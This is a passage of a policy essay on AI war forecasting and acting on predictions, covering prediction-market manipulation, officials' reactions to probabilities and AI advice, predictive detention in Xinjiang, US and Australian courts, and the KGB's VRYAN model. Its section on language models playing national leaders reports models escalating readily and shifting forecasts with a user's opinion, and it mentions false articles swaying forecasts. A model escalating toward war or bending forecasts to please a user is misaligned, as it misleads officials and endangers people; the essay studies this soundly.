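In the second case, gamblers tried to change a true report. On 10 March 2026 an Iranian missile hit open ground near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh, and Emanuel Fabian reported it for The Times of Israel. Gamblers had bet more than $14 million on Polymarket on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under the market's rules an intercepted missile did not count. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian (2026) describes how people pressed him to write that the missile had been intercepted. They circulated a forged email in which he appeared to agree, offered him money and threatened his life. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he told the Washington Post that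 he had at least considered changing the report, but he left it as it was and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

Both cases show that people will corrupt, or try to corrupt, military news for sums that are trivial to a government, though neither was an attempt to start a war.

Insider trading is a different problem, because it tends to make prices more accurate. Lazarus reports in *The Ultimate Price of Prediction Markets* that American prosecutors allege a soldier who helped plan the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 bet about $33,000 on Maduro's removal and made more than $409,000. But cases like this also make a fake insider bet more believable, because after several real leaks, an official or an AI forecaster has good reason to take an overnight jump in the price of a war contract seriously.

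### Would secret sources solve the problem?

An intelligence agency is better placed to defend against fabricated news than a company that searches the web. It controls its own archive, so it could use the combined defence, and nobody can insert a false satellite image into the archive just by publishing a press release. The agency can also record and verify where each report came from, which a list of approved sources requires.

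Authentication shows who sent a report or which sensor recorded it, but not whether the report is true. States have long staged deceptions to mislead such sources. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade Germany that the main invasion of France would come at Calais. In 1973 Egypt disguised its preparations for attacking Israel as another military exercise. The American strikes on Iran in June 2025 also relied on deception, including decoy bombers, as the Anti-Corruption Data Collective notes. In each case, a working sensor could have recorded something misleading. A human source can also lie, as one did about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion.

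Secrecy can make such a deception harder to catch. Thousands of people can look for mistakes in a public report, but perhaps only a few dozen can read a classified one. A secret archive may also hold few reports about a particular rival, so a false one would be a larger share of what the system reads. In Lu and Zhang's tests, forecasts changed most when false articles made up most of the material.

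Neither team tested classified sources, so the size of the effect there is unknown. An agency could still rerun a forecast with one report removed at a time. If the probability of attack falls from 0.8 to 0.2 without one intercepted message, the case for a strike depends on that message, and analysts should try to confirm it before anyone acts. This test would work less well against a state that planted the same story in several places, because removing any one report would leave the others.

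## Experiments on how officials and models respond to forecasts

A forecast based entirely on genuine reports can still lead to a bad decision if the reader misunderstands it, trusts it too much or ignores it. Researchers have tested how officials react to probabilities, how soldiers react to advice from AI, and what language models do when asked to play a national leader. None of these experiments gave officials an AI system's probability of attack and asked whether to strike first, so each covers only part of the decision.

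### Numbers or words

Many people in intelligence work worry that a number makes a guess look scientific. If they are right, an official who reads "80%" will be more willing to act than one who reads "very likely".

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether officials respond differently to probabilities given in words and in percentages. The 407 officials were studying at two American military colleges, and most were officers at about the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel. They read fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to another country's forces. Some, chosen at random, saw probabilities in the kind of words that intelligence agencies use, and the others saw percentages. In one version of the hostage scenario, for example, the hostages were either "likely" to be at the suspected site or had a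 65% chance of being there. The officials then used seven-point scales to rate their support for going ahead and for waiting to gather more information. Members of the public did the same online.

| Group | Scenarios | Change in support when given numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials, first college | All | −0.10 (could easily be chance) |
| The same group | Hostage rescue, middle version | −0.92 |
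| 199 officials, second college | Hostage rescue, middle version | −0.81 |
| 1,458 members of the public | All | −0.45 |

No group was more willing to act when given numbers. Friedman and colleagues conclude that numbers make decision-makers more cautious, but for officials the evidence comes almost entirely from one scenario. In the first group, that scenario's result was the only one of nine that was statistically significant, so it might have been due to chance. The second group saw only that scenario and reacted in nearly the same way, which makes the result more believable. The second group was also more willing to wait for more information when given numbers, with average support for delay rising from 3.1 to 4.1.

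One possible explanation is that people take a word like "likely" to mean more than 65%. *Value of Precision* recounts that President Kennedy made a similar mistake over the Bay of Pigs, when he took the Joint Chiefs' "fair chance" to mean that the odds were favourable. A figure of 65% also draws attention to the 35% chance that the rescuers will find an empty building.

This caution may not carry over to a forecast of attack. In the hostage scenario, doubt was a reason to hold back, but when a rival may be about to attack, waiting is dangerous too. An official who reads "80%" might think mainly about the 80% chance of an attack or the 20% chance that none is coming.

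In a second experiment, the first group of officials, along with members of the public, gave probabilities for 35 statements about world affairs. Those who had to use numbers were more overconfident than those who used words, and the effect was greatest among the least accurate participants. This is a reason not to ask untrained officials for their own percentages in a crisis, though training may help. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence among national security officials.

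### The Abbottabad estimates

In the spring of 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to send troops to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. Analysts and officials gave him estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there, ranging from 30% or 40% to 95%. Obama later said he had found the discussion confusing. He ordered a raid, and American forces found and killed bin Laden there.

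Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that a range like this can always be reduced to a single number. If a president thinks estimates of 0.4 and 0.8 are equally likely to be right, the combined probability that bin Laden is there is 0.6 (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8). The range adds nothing to that figure if the decision has to be made immediately.

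Better estimates should get more weight. In a 2014 interview carried by the radio station WUSF, Friedman said that by calling the odds 50-50, Obama had given the most weight to the lowest estimates, which were the least credible. Suppose four advisers had said 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. Their simple average is 0.69. To reach 0.50 while weighting the other three equally, the president would have to give the lowest estimate about 74% of the weight. Extremising the average (moving it further from 0.50) would be risky here, since the advisers had probably read much the same file.

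The economist John Kay argues in *The Point Of Probabilities* that by "50-50" Obama meant he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not that the odds were even. Obama also complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty", and Kay's may well be the better account of what he meant. But ordering the raid still implies that Obama treated the chance of finding bin Laden as high enough to justify the risk.

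Obama felt the numbers had hidden uncertainty. Friedman and Zeckhauser think a statement of confidence in an estimate is most useful when it shows how far new information might move the probability. Suppose the estimate is 0.6 and the raid is worthwhile only above 0.5. If another month of surveillance couldn't change the estimate, waiting would achieve nothing and would risk a leak. If surveillance were equally likely to move the estimate to 0.9 or 0.3, waiting might prevent a pointless raid.

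The official with a forecast of 0.8 for an attack within 30 days could likewise ask the AI system what the forecast might be by Friday. Suppose there is an 80% chance that new satellite images will raise it to 0.95 and a 20% chance that they will lower it to 0.20. The average is still 0.8, as it has to be if the forecast is consistent. But an official who strikes today has a one-in-five chance of ordering a strike that Friday's images would have shown to be a mistake, so the country should wait until then if it can do so safely.

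Abbottabad was in one important way an easier case than a forecast of attack, because the raid itself revealed whether bin Laden was in the compound. A strike on a rival's airfields would not reveal whether the rival would have attacked.

### When people follow a machine's advice

Militaries have killed people both by trusting machines too much, which researchers call automation bias, and by trusting them too little, which they call algorithm aversion. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews killed two British airmen and one American in two accidents in which the system misidentified their aircraft. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

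*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on the subject, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had a few seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then recommended an answer, which was randomly right or wrong, and the participant could change their answer.

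People who knew the least about AI switched their answers after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with moderate knowledge and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The pattern fits that explanation, but some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake. People also switched more often when the picture was harder to make out, and less often if they had done well in practice.

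People followed the human adviser more often than the AI when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, but they followed the AI more often when the adviser was described as still being tested. Many people apparently expect even an unfinished algorithm to beat an inexperienced analyst, which is a poor assumption to make about a new forecasting system.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. Using a statistical model, they estimated that cadets had an 8% chance of following the AI when it was wrong and a careful look would have shown the error, compared with 18% for the others. Cadets were also more influenced by whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested. Their training may explain this, but the study can't show that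 because the cadets differed from the public in other ways. For example, they got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

The study also reports, as evidence of algorithm aversion, that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds where the participant agreed with the AI from the start. The number of rounds analyzed roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. If the rounds with initial agreement were included, a cadet who was right and kept the same answer was counted as having rejected good advice.

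Kahn and colleagues left the hardest rounds out of this comparison because a key feature of the aircraft was hidden and nobody could check the advice by looking. An official reading a forecast of attack is more like a cadet in those rounds. The cadets' good judgement in the easier rounds is therefore only weak evidence about how officers would treat a forecast.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a more realistic study published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested decisions to use force in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The experiments used a replica of a real AI targeting system. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if many civilians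 might die. The researchers found no automation bias. When participants received more detailed information, the difference between human and AI sources disappeared.

This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. How they behave in a war is less clear. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) wondered whether participants were more careful because researchers were watching, and pointed to reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved some AI-generated targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong.

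More detailed explanations may help soldiers judge a recommendation, as the study's abstract suggests, but they could equally make a bad recommendation more persuasive. This risk is greater with AI forecasters, because their written explanations often don't show which source determined the probability.

Responses also seem to depend on how much authority the AI has. Christopher Whyte ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals. According to a summary by the VCU Wilder School, where he teaches, participants behaved much as they would in an ordinary crisis when AI was only an aid. When it could make decisions itself, they hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in strategic decisions, and found that they trusted it more when it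 had non-lethal uses, some human control and international oversight. An AI forecaster that only supplies a probability would count as a non-lethal aid, so it may meet less resistance than a system that orders strikes, even if its forecast leads to a strike.

Shereshevsky worries more about the scale of AI recommendations than about deference to them. He and Yuval Shany argue that armies have often shown restraint partly because they could not find every lawful target, and that AI removes that limit. Forecasts could similarly give officials more occasions to use force. In the earlier example with about 104 false alarms a year, officials who dismissed 99% of them would still order about one unnecessary strike a year.

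### Language models in the leader's role

Some researchers have asked models, instead of people, to make the decision. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play against each other in simulated conflicts to see how readily they would escalate. According to Chupilkin's *The Prompt War* (2025), the main finding of such studies is that models have a strong tendency to escalate and behave less predictably than people. But the models react to each other over several rounds, so it is hard to identify what made any of them escalate.

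Chupilkin therefore asked one question many times, varying its details. In his "preemptive war" scenario, the model plays the leader of a nuclear-armed power. Intelligence services warn that a country under sanctions may be rebuilding weapons of mass destruction, and advisers present a plan to seize its capital. No attack is imminent, so the war would be preventive rather than preemptive, and the scenario closely resembles Iraq in 2003. The model answers on a scale from 0 (definitely not invade) to 100 (definitely invade). Seven details each had two possible values, which made 128 versions, and Chupilkin ran each one 100 times on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is long out of date.

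The average answer was 33, and 18% of answers were above 50. The table shows how much each detail changed the score.

| Detail | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Domestic support of 65% instead of 25% | +24.0 |
| Probability of quick victory at least 70%, instead of at most 30% | +23.6 |
| Universal instead of limited international condemnation | −9.8 |
| At least 10,000 of the invader's troops killed, instead of at most 1,000 | −6.5 |
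| At least 10,000 civilians killed, instead of at most 5,000 | −6.0 |
| Economic loss of at least 5% of GDP, instead of at most 2% | −6.0 |
| Window of opportunity closing soon | +2.7 (could be chance) |

Chupilkin is concerned that the harms of war influenced the model less than popularity and the prospect of winning. The experiment only partly supports this, because the four harms together lower the score by about 28 points, more than either public support or probable victory raises it. The effect sizes also depend on the values he chose. Doubling civilian deaths from 5,000 to 10,000 is a smaller change than going from probable defeat to probable victory, so the model's weaker reaction to it does not prove that the model gave civilian deaths less weight.

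The probability in this experiment is the probability of victory. Chupilkin never varied the chance that the other country had the weapons or would use them, so the results don't show whether there is a threshold probability at which the model would strike first. A researcher could easily test this by raising the chance of an attack from 10% to 90% while keeping the other details fixed.

He tested four other models on a different scenario resembling Russia's position just before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Their average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A closing window of opportunity raised Claude's score by 19 points. A higher chance of victory lowered it by 8, although it raised the other models' scores. A government that asked one model whether to go to war would therefore get advice that depended heavily on which model it used.

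More recent work tests newer models and uses other measures. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) puts frontier models into simulated nuclear crises and describes their reasoning as sophisticated. Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) proposes scoring models in simulated conflicts on how often they target civilian sites and sites with both civilian and military uses. Neither sophisticated reasoning nor lawful targeting would show that a model can estimate how likely a real rival is to attack.

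### From role-play to a forecast

Ordering an attack and predicting one are different tasks. A model that is reckless when playing a president could still give well-calibrated probabilities. Chupilkin suspects that GPT-4o's very low scores reflect restrictions its developer built in, but a model trained to avoid ordering violence may still be able to predict that somebody else will order it. Five newer models, for example, correctly predicted the American strikes on Iran in 2026.

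An agency might use role-play to make a forecast by asking a model to play the rival's leader a hundred times and reporting the share of runs in which it orders an attack as the probability. In Chupilkin's Ukraine-like scenario, counting every score above 50 as an order to invade would give a forecast of 0.1% with GPT-4o and 37% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures average over favourable and unfavourable conditions, so they are not real forecasts of the 2022 invasion. But the difference between the models shows that an agency could mistake a model's own reluctance or aggression for the rival's. It would need to score such simulations against past crises before using them, as it would any other forecasts.

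A single conversation can also combine the two tasks. An official may ask for the probability of attack, then for the case for striking, and then for an updated probability. The model's own argument for a strike may influence the second probability. To test for this, a developer could ask for the same forecast in a fresh conversation, after the user has argued for a strike, and after the user has argued against one. If the evidence about the rival is identical each time but the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when the user favours a strike, the user's opinion is influencing the forecast.

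## Detaining people on a prediction: the record of systems in use

Police and judges already act on forecasts of harm, often enough to leave a record. Experiments can only suggest what officials would do with such forecasts. Some courts have also released people whom a system rated as dangerous, so researchers could see what those people did next. Researchers can't do the same after a first strike, because they can't observe what the target would have done otherwise.

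### Xinjiang's weekly lists of suspects

In late 2016 the Chinese government began a campaign of mass detention in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live. Credible estimates put the number of Uyghurs and other Muslims held in camps at up to a million. Police found many of these detainees through the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a system that collects data on the region's residents and sends officials the names of people it marks as suspicious. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes what researchers learned by reverse-engineering a copy of the app that officials used.

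The platform drew on checkpoints, security cameras and devices that picked up the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. It also used records of parcels, electricity and petrol. Officials visited people at home and entered their details, down to their height in centimetres. The app prompted officials to investigate people who used more electricity than normal, carried a phone registered to someone else or left their home area without permission. It listed 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and treated "often avoiding using the front door" as a warning sign.

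Chinese authorities have promoted the platform as predictive technology, but apart from facial recognition, outsiders have seen little machine learning in it. Much of what they saw seemed to run on fixed rules, such as one that called for an investigation if a car's driver was not its registered owner. Kang (2025), in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick*, reports that administrators also scored residents, often out of 100, with deductions for growing a beard, being aged 15 to 55 or being Uyghur. Human Rights Watch could not examine the central system, which may have used more advanced statistics. But neither the app nor the scores gave a probability that someone would commit a defined crime by a set date, so nobody could have checked their calibration.

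The platform supplied names, and local officials decided what to do with them. A secret bulletin, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017), told them to base the measure on the tags attached to each person, with more tags generally meaning harsher treatment. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, published the bulletin in 2019 as part of a leak called the China Cables. It reports what happened to the 24,412 people whom the platform flagged in southern Xinjiang between 19 and 25 June 2017:

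| Outcome | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" (the camps) | 15,683 | 64% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Placed under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Officials could not yet detain them | 5,508 | 23% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

Officials detained 87% of the people on the list, not counting those they could not yet detain. The table has no row for people whom officials checked and cleared. Some names belonged to people who had moved away or died, and the bulletin called cases that were hard to check "risks within risks". Missing information therefore counted as a sign of danger, when it should have made officials less sure.

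A leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture gives reasons for individual detentions. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020) found that the authorities cited terrorism or extremism for only about 10% of the detainees, and accused none of that 10% of committing or plotting violence. About four in five of that 10% were on the list because of something a relative had done. The platform flagged one woman for "links to sensitive countries" after she received four calls from her sister's foreign number.

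Human checks did little to correct the lists. An official told Human Rights Watch that the authorities had set quotas for arrests, so officials detained people who were lazy, drunk or quarrelsome and accused them of extremism. Later, officials grew tired of the work and asked leading questions so they could record that everything was fine. A former government engineer told Kang that officers heard that "computers cannot lie", although engineers at a company supplying the software had to rush to fix a bug that had wrongly classed hundreds of people as high-risk, so that those people could go free.

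The Xinjiang government says it uses surveillance to prevent terrorism and crime and does not target any ethnic group. Even a fall in violence would not show that the platform had picked the right people, because detaining tens of thousands of people at random would also prevent some attacks. Xinjiang is evidence of what can happen when officials must act on a list and nobody rewards them for finding mistakes in it. It is a poor test of what an accurate forecaster could do, because the platform never had to predict anything definite.

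### American defendants awaiting trial

American courts have much better records. Judges there decide whether to release defendants before trial, and many see a risk score first. The most widely used tool in state courts is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. It uses a fixed statistical formula that combines a defendant's age and criminal record. The PSA rates the risk of new crime and the risk of missing a court date, each from 1 to 6, and flags a high risk of violence.

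Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023), in *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness*, followed 15,134 people charged with felonies (serious crimes) in and around Albuquerque, New Mexico, and released before trial between 2017 and 2021.

| Released defendants | Number | New violent charge | New violent felony charge | No new charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15,134 | 5% | 3% | 82% |
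| Top score for new crime, plus violence flag | 453 | 11% | 7% | 71% |
| Prosecutor sought detention, judge refused | 1,411 | 7% | 4% | 78% |

The score carries some information, since defendants in the highest-risk group were about twice as likely as the average defendant to face a new violent charge. A top score with a violence flag has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, the measure used earlier for warnings of war. But 89% of the 453 defendants in this group faced no new violent charge. Detaining all of them would have prevented at most 51 of the 750 cases in which a released defendant faced a new violent charge, and would have jailed 323 people who faced no new charge of any kind.

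A charge is a rough measure of crime. Americans report only about half of aggravated assaults to the police, so some of the 323 may have committed unreported crimes. On the other hand, a study in Los Angeles found that fewer than a third of new arrests of people awaiting trial led to convictions.

The table also leaves out everyone who stayed in jail until trial. Judges in Albuquerque grant about half of prosecutors' requests for detention, presumably in the cases with the strongest evidence, so the defendants they release are probably less dangerous than those they detain. Suppose judges had detained another 200 people with the top score and the violence flag. The rate for the whole group would be 8% instead of 11% if none of the 200 would have faced a new violent charge if released, and 38% if all of them would have. The released defendants' records can't show where in that range the true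 rate lies.

Detaining someone, like striking preemptively, usually prevents anyone from learning whether the prediction behind it was right, but predictions made in court can occasionally be checked. In 1981 a federal judge barred New York from detaining juveniles preventively. The order led to the release of 74 young people whom other judges had chosen to detain, so researchers could check those judges' predictions.

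The low percentages did not reassure New Mexico's politicians. A spokesperson for the governor pointed out that prosecutors had charged nearly 100 released defendants with new violent felonies, and that each case meant a victim and a family. Moore and colleagues reply that the public hears about those victims but seldom about people who lose a job or home because a court jailed them unnecessarily. Officials deciding whether to strike may feel similar pressure, since voters would blame them for an attack they failed to stop but might never learn that a strike had been unnecessary.

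### Australia's withheld study

Australian courts can keep convicted terrorists in prison after their sentences end. Under Division 105A of the Criminal Code, a judge can order up to three more years if satisfied "to a high degree of probability" that the prisoner poses an unacceptable risk of committing a serious terrorist offence. This standard applies to the judge's conclusion that the risk is unacceptable, so the offence itself need not be likely. For example, a judge could be almost certain that a 5% chance of a bombing is unacceptable.

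An expert, usually a clinical psychologist, assesses the risk using VERA-2R, a tool for structured human judgement. The expert works through a set list of factors, such as the prisoner's beliefs and intentions, and then forms an overall opinion. AUSPUBLAW's *That funny feeling in Division 105A of the Criminal Code* (2024) notes that the Department of Home Affairs was the only body in Australia with a licence to use VERA-2R.

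The department paid Corner and Taylor, two researchers at the Australian National University, to test VERA-2R and a second tool, Radar. Their report, *Testing the Reliability, Validity and Equity of Terrorism Risk Assessment Instruments*, was highly critical. Corner wrote, in a passage quoted in Justinian's *Brandis era terror laws ripe for parody*, that VERA-2R "lacks a strong theoretical and empirical foundation". She also said the department's control of the licence made research on the tool virtually impossible.

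The department received the study in 2020, about six months before the government asked a court to keep Abdul Nacer Benbrika, who had been convicted over terrorist plots, in prison beyond his sentence. Neither Benbrika nor the judge knew the study existed, and the judge ordered his continued detention. Grant Donaldson, then the independent monitor of Australia's security laws, revealed the omission in a review published in March 2023. Justinian's *In a Corner* reports that he called it shocking and recommended abolishing continuing detention orders.

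Benbrika left prison under supervision in December 2023. AAP's *Peter Dutton referred to national security watchdog* reports that the government had stopped seeking his detention, partly because of the study. Justice Elizabeth Hollingworth, who made the supervision order, said the government clearly should have disclosed the study. The government had also failed to disclose four other expert reports, and she referred these failures to the office of the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor.

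News outlets, including The New Daily (2023), summarised the study as finding that the tools predicted no better than a coin toss. If that is right, a high rating has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change a judge's estimate of the risk. Some of the evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. According to Shepparton News' *Secret report on terrorist assessment reveals problems*, Corner and Taylor identified more than 1,500 variables associated with radicalisation and violent extremism, and VERA-2R covered only 14.2% of them. A tool can leave out most variables and still predict well if it includes the most predictive ones; the PSA uses only age and criminal record. The department continued to defend both tools in 2023. A direct test would be difficult because Australia releases so few convicted terrorists.

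The withheld study matters even if VERA-2R works better than its critics think. Australia has independent courts, and its law requires the government to disclose evidence that helps the prisoner, but a man still spent three years in prison without his lawyers seeing the main evidence against the method. A government considering a strike would face no such court or opposing lawyer, and the agency running its AI forecaster could withhold an unfavourable test just as easily.

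Courts also have milder options than detention. In 2026 the Federal Court of Australia made an interim control order, which restricts a person's life outside prison, against someone convicted of a terrorism-related offence. Such an order lets the authorities see what the person does, although the restrictions may also affect what they do.

### What probability would justify a month in jail?

None of these systems has an agreed threshold probability for detention. Mayson noted in *Dangerous Defendants* (2018) that American reformers were adopting risk scores with almost no public debate about how much risk should justify detention. In Kentucky, about 8% of the defendants whom the PSA flagged for violence were rearrested on a violent charge within six months. In New Jersey, judges could detain a defendant on the tool's recommendation alone.

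Mayson asks readers to imagine that a state runs a similar tool on everyone who visits its driving licence office, and briefly detains anyone the tool gives at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months. The 16% figure comes from the high-risk group on a Florida pretrial tool. Most people would object. Mayson argues that if a 16% risk is too low to justify detaining a driver, it is also too low to justify detaining a defendant, because there is no clear constitutional, moral or practical reason to treat them differently when the feared crime is unrelated to the pending charge.

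One could object that the defendant has probably already done something wrong. This recalls McMahan's view that people become liable to harm through their own actions. Mayson answers that courts must presume defendants innocent until trial. An official could use her comparison to test a reason for war. If a forecast of 80% would justify bombing a rival but not a friendly country, the case for bombing the rival must depend on something besides the probability.

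Mayson did not propose a number in that article. She and Megan Stevenson later tried to find one in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022) by asking people to imagine being in jail and being the victim of a crime, and to compare the two. The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. People who had been in jail or victims of crime gave similar answers.

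As in the airfield example, the threshold probability is the harm done divided by the harm prevented. A month in jail is as harmful as one assault, so detaining someone for a month to prevent an assault would require certainty. If harm grows in proportion to time, the threshold for two weeks is about one half. The Appeal's *Virtually no one is dangerous enough to justify jail* uses that benchmark, a 50% chance of a serious crime within two weeks. But in the highest-risk group on one widely used tool, 2.5% of people are rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such offence. The harm done would equal the harm prevented only if a month of a detainee's life counted for one fortieth as much as a month of anyone else's.

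Hypothetical choices are an uncertain guide to how bad jail or an assault really is, but the survey would have to be wrong by a factor of 40 to reverse the result. The type of crime makes a larger difference. If people thought being murdered was as bad as ten years in jail, which surely understates the harm, the threshold probability for detaining someone for a month to prevent a murder would be 1 in 120, or 0.8%. For a bombing that would kill 50 people, it would be 1 in 6,000.

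That is the best argument for detaining people who might commit terrorism, but it has the same weakness as the argument for striking at a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. No tool has a record that could distinguish a risk of 1 in 6,000 from one of 1 in 60,000. Even ordinary murder is too rare to predict easily. In Albuquerque, prosecutors charged only 11 of the 15,134 released defendants with a new violent felony of the most serious degree.

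### Are judges any better?

A judge without a risk score still has to decide whom to detain before trial, and may decide worse. Many American courts set bail, a sum that defendants must pay to go free, so poor defendants stay in jail while richer and possibly more dangerous ones leave. On a typical day, about half a million Americans are in jail awaiting trial. A tool that identified low-risk defendants could help courts release many of them.

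*Predicting Violence* (Baughman and McIntyre, 2011) analysed more than 100,000 cases from American cities and concluded that courts might be able to release 25% more defendants while reducing crime. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) reached a similar conclusion using a machine-learning model of cases in New York City. It estimated that following the model's ranking could reduce crime by up to 25% with no increase in detention, or detention by up to 42% with no increase in crime. The paper's main measure of "crime" was failure to appear in court, which is easier to observe than violence.

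Kleinberg and colleagues also partly solved the problem of missing outcomes. Strict and lenient judges received similar cases, so the researchers could take the defendants whom lenient judges had released, and whose conduct after release was known, and check which of them the model would have detained. They could then compare the model's extra detentions with those of the stricter judges. Nobody could do this for war, because governments do not face large numbers of similar crises in which some leaders strike and others wait.

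The comparison with prosecutors in Albuquerque also favours the score. Of its highest-risk group, 7% faced a new violent felony charge, compared with 4% of the people prosecutors had tried and failed to detain. This is a little unfair to the prosecutors, because judges had already granted their strongest requests. Moore and colleagues note that courts that have adopted risk scores have had mixed results. The estimated gains also assume that judges follow the ranking.

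The evidence is strongest for using scores to decide whom to release, because the scores only need to rank defendants better than a judge does. To justify detaining a particular person, that person's actual risk must be high, and even the highest-risk groups on these tools fall far below the threshold that Stevenson and Mayson's survey implies.

### The European ban and its limits

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act bans predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The law firm Wiggin gives the example of a police force that predicts crime from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

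The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* notes in a later article in the same series that the Act does not ban crime prediction in general. It allows systems that support an assessment based on verifiable facts, so lawyers could argue over whether a past conviction is a sufficient factual basis for predicting a different, future crime.

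The ban might not cover any of the three systems described here, even if a European government used them. It applies only to AI systems, and the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which seems to describe much of the Xinjiang platform. VERA-2R assessments are made by a psychologist, not an AI system. The PSA's fixed formula may also fall outside the definition, although its developers chose the weights by analysing data.

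The Act's exclusion for systems used only for national security would also let a security service use an AI forecaster to predict from people's profiles who will become a terrorist. If the police used the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would apply to that use. The exclusion does not suspend other laws, so a person detained because of such a forecast could still challenge the detention under the European Convention on Human Rights.

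## Case histories: the Soviet warning model, Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2026

A court can occasionally test a prediction about a person by releasing them, but governments can hardly ever test a warning of war. Inquiries and opened archives do sometimes show what advisers told leaders and how much of it was true. The closest case to an AI forecaster of attack is a computer model that the KGB, the Soviet security service, ran from 1979. It was meant to warn the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, when the United States might be tempted to strike first.

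### The KGB's computer model

Most public knowledge of the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, partly declassified in 2015. The KGB called the model VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive overall superiority, so they had the computer compare the two countries' strength using 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data. They reportedly chose the kinds of factors they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

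The model fixed American power at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it:

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The Soviet Union's actual score by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical; any lower would be dangerously inferior |

The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A partly redacted passage in the report describes a preemptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. But the Advisory Board found no link between the model and any military plan, and no evidence that the Politburo had drawn up contingency plans based on it.

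A score of 45 did not correspond to any probability of attack by a given date, so no number of quiet months could have proved it wrong. The KGB assumed that Soviet weakness would invite an attack, but the Soviet Union grew much weaker after 1984 and broke up in 1991, and the United States did not attack. Soviet nuclear weapons could still have destroyed American cities, which probably mattered more than the size of the Soviet workforce.

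The Advisory Board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers. The leaders' fear of a surprise attack had some basis. American simulations suggested that after such an attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime aims.

### How collection orders fed the alarm

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its senior officers that the new Reagan administration was actively preparing for war. He made watching for signs of a nuclear attack their top priority. Moscow asked its officers abroad to monitor military bases and government offices, as well as banks, slaughterhouses and the movement of rare paintings. From February 1983 its offices in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new.

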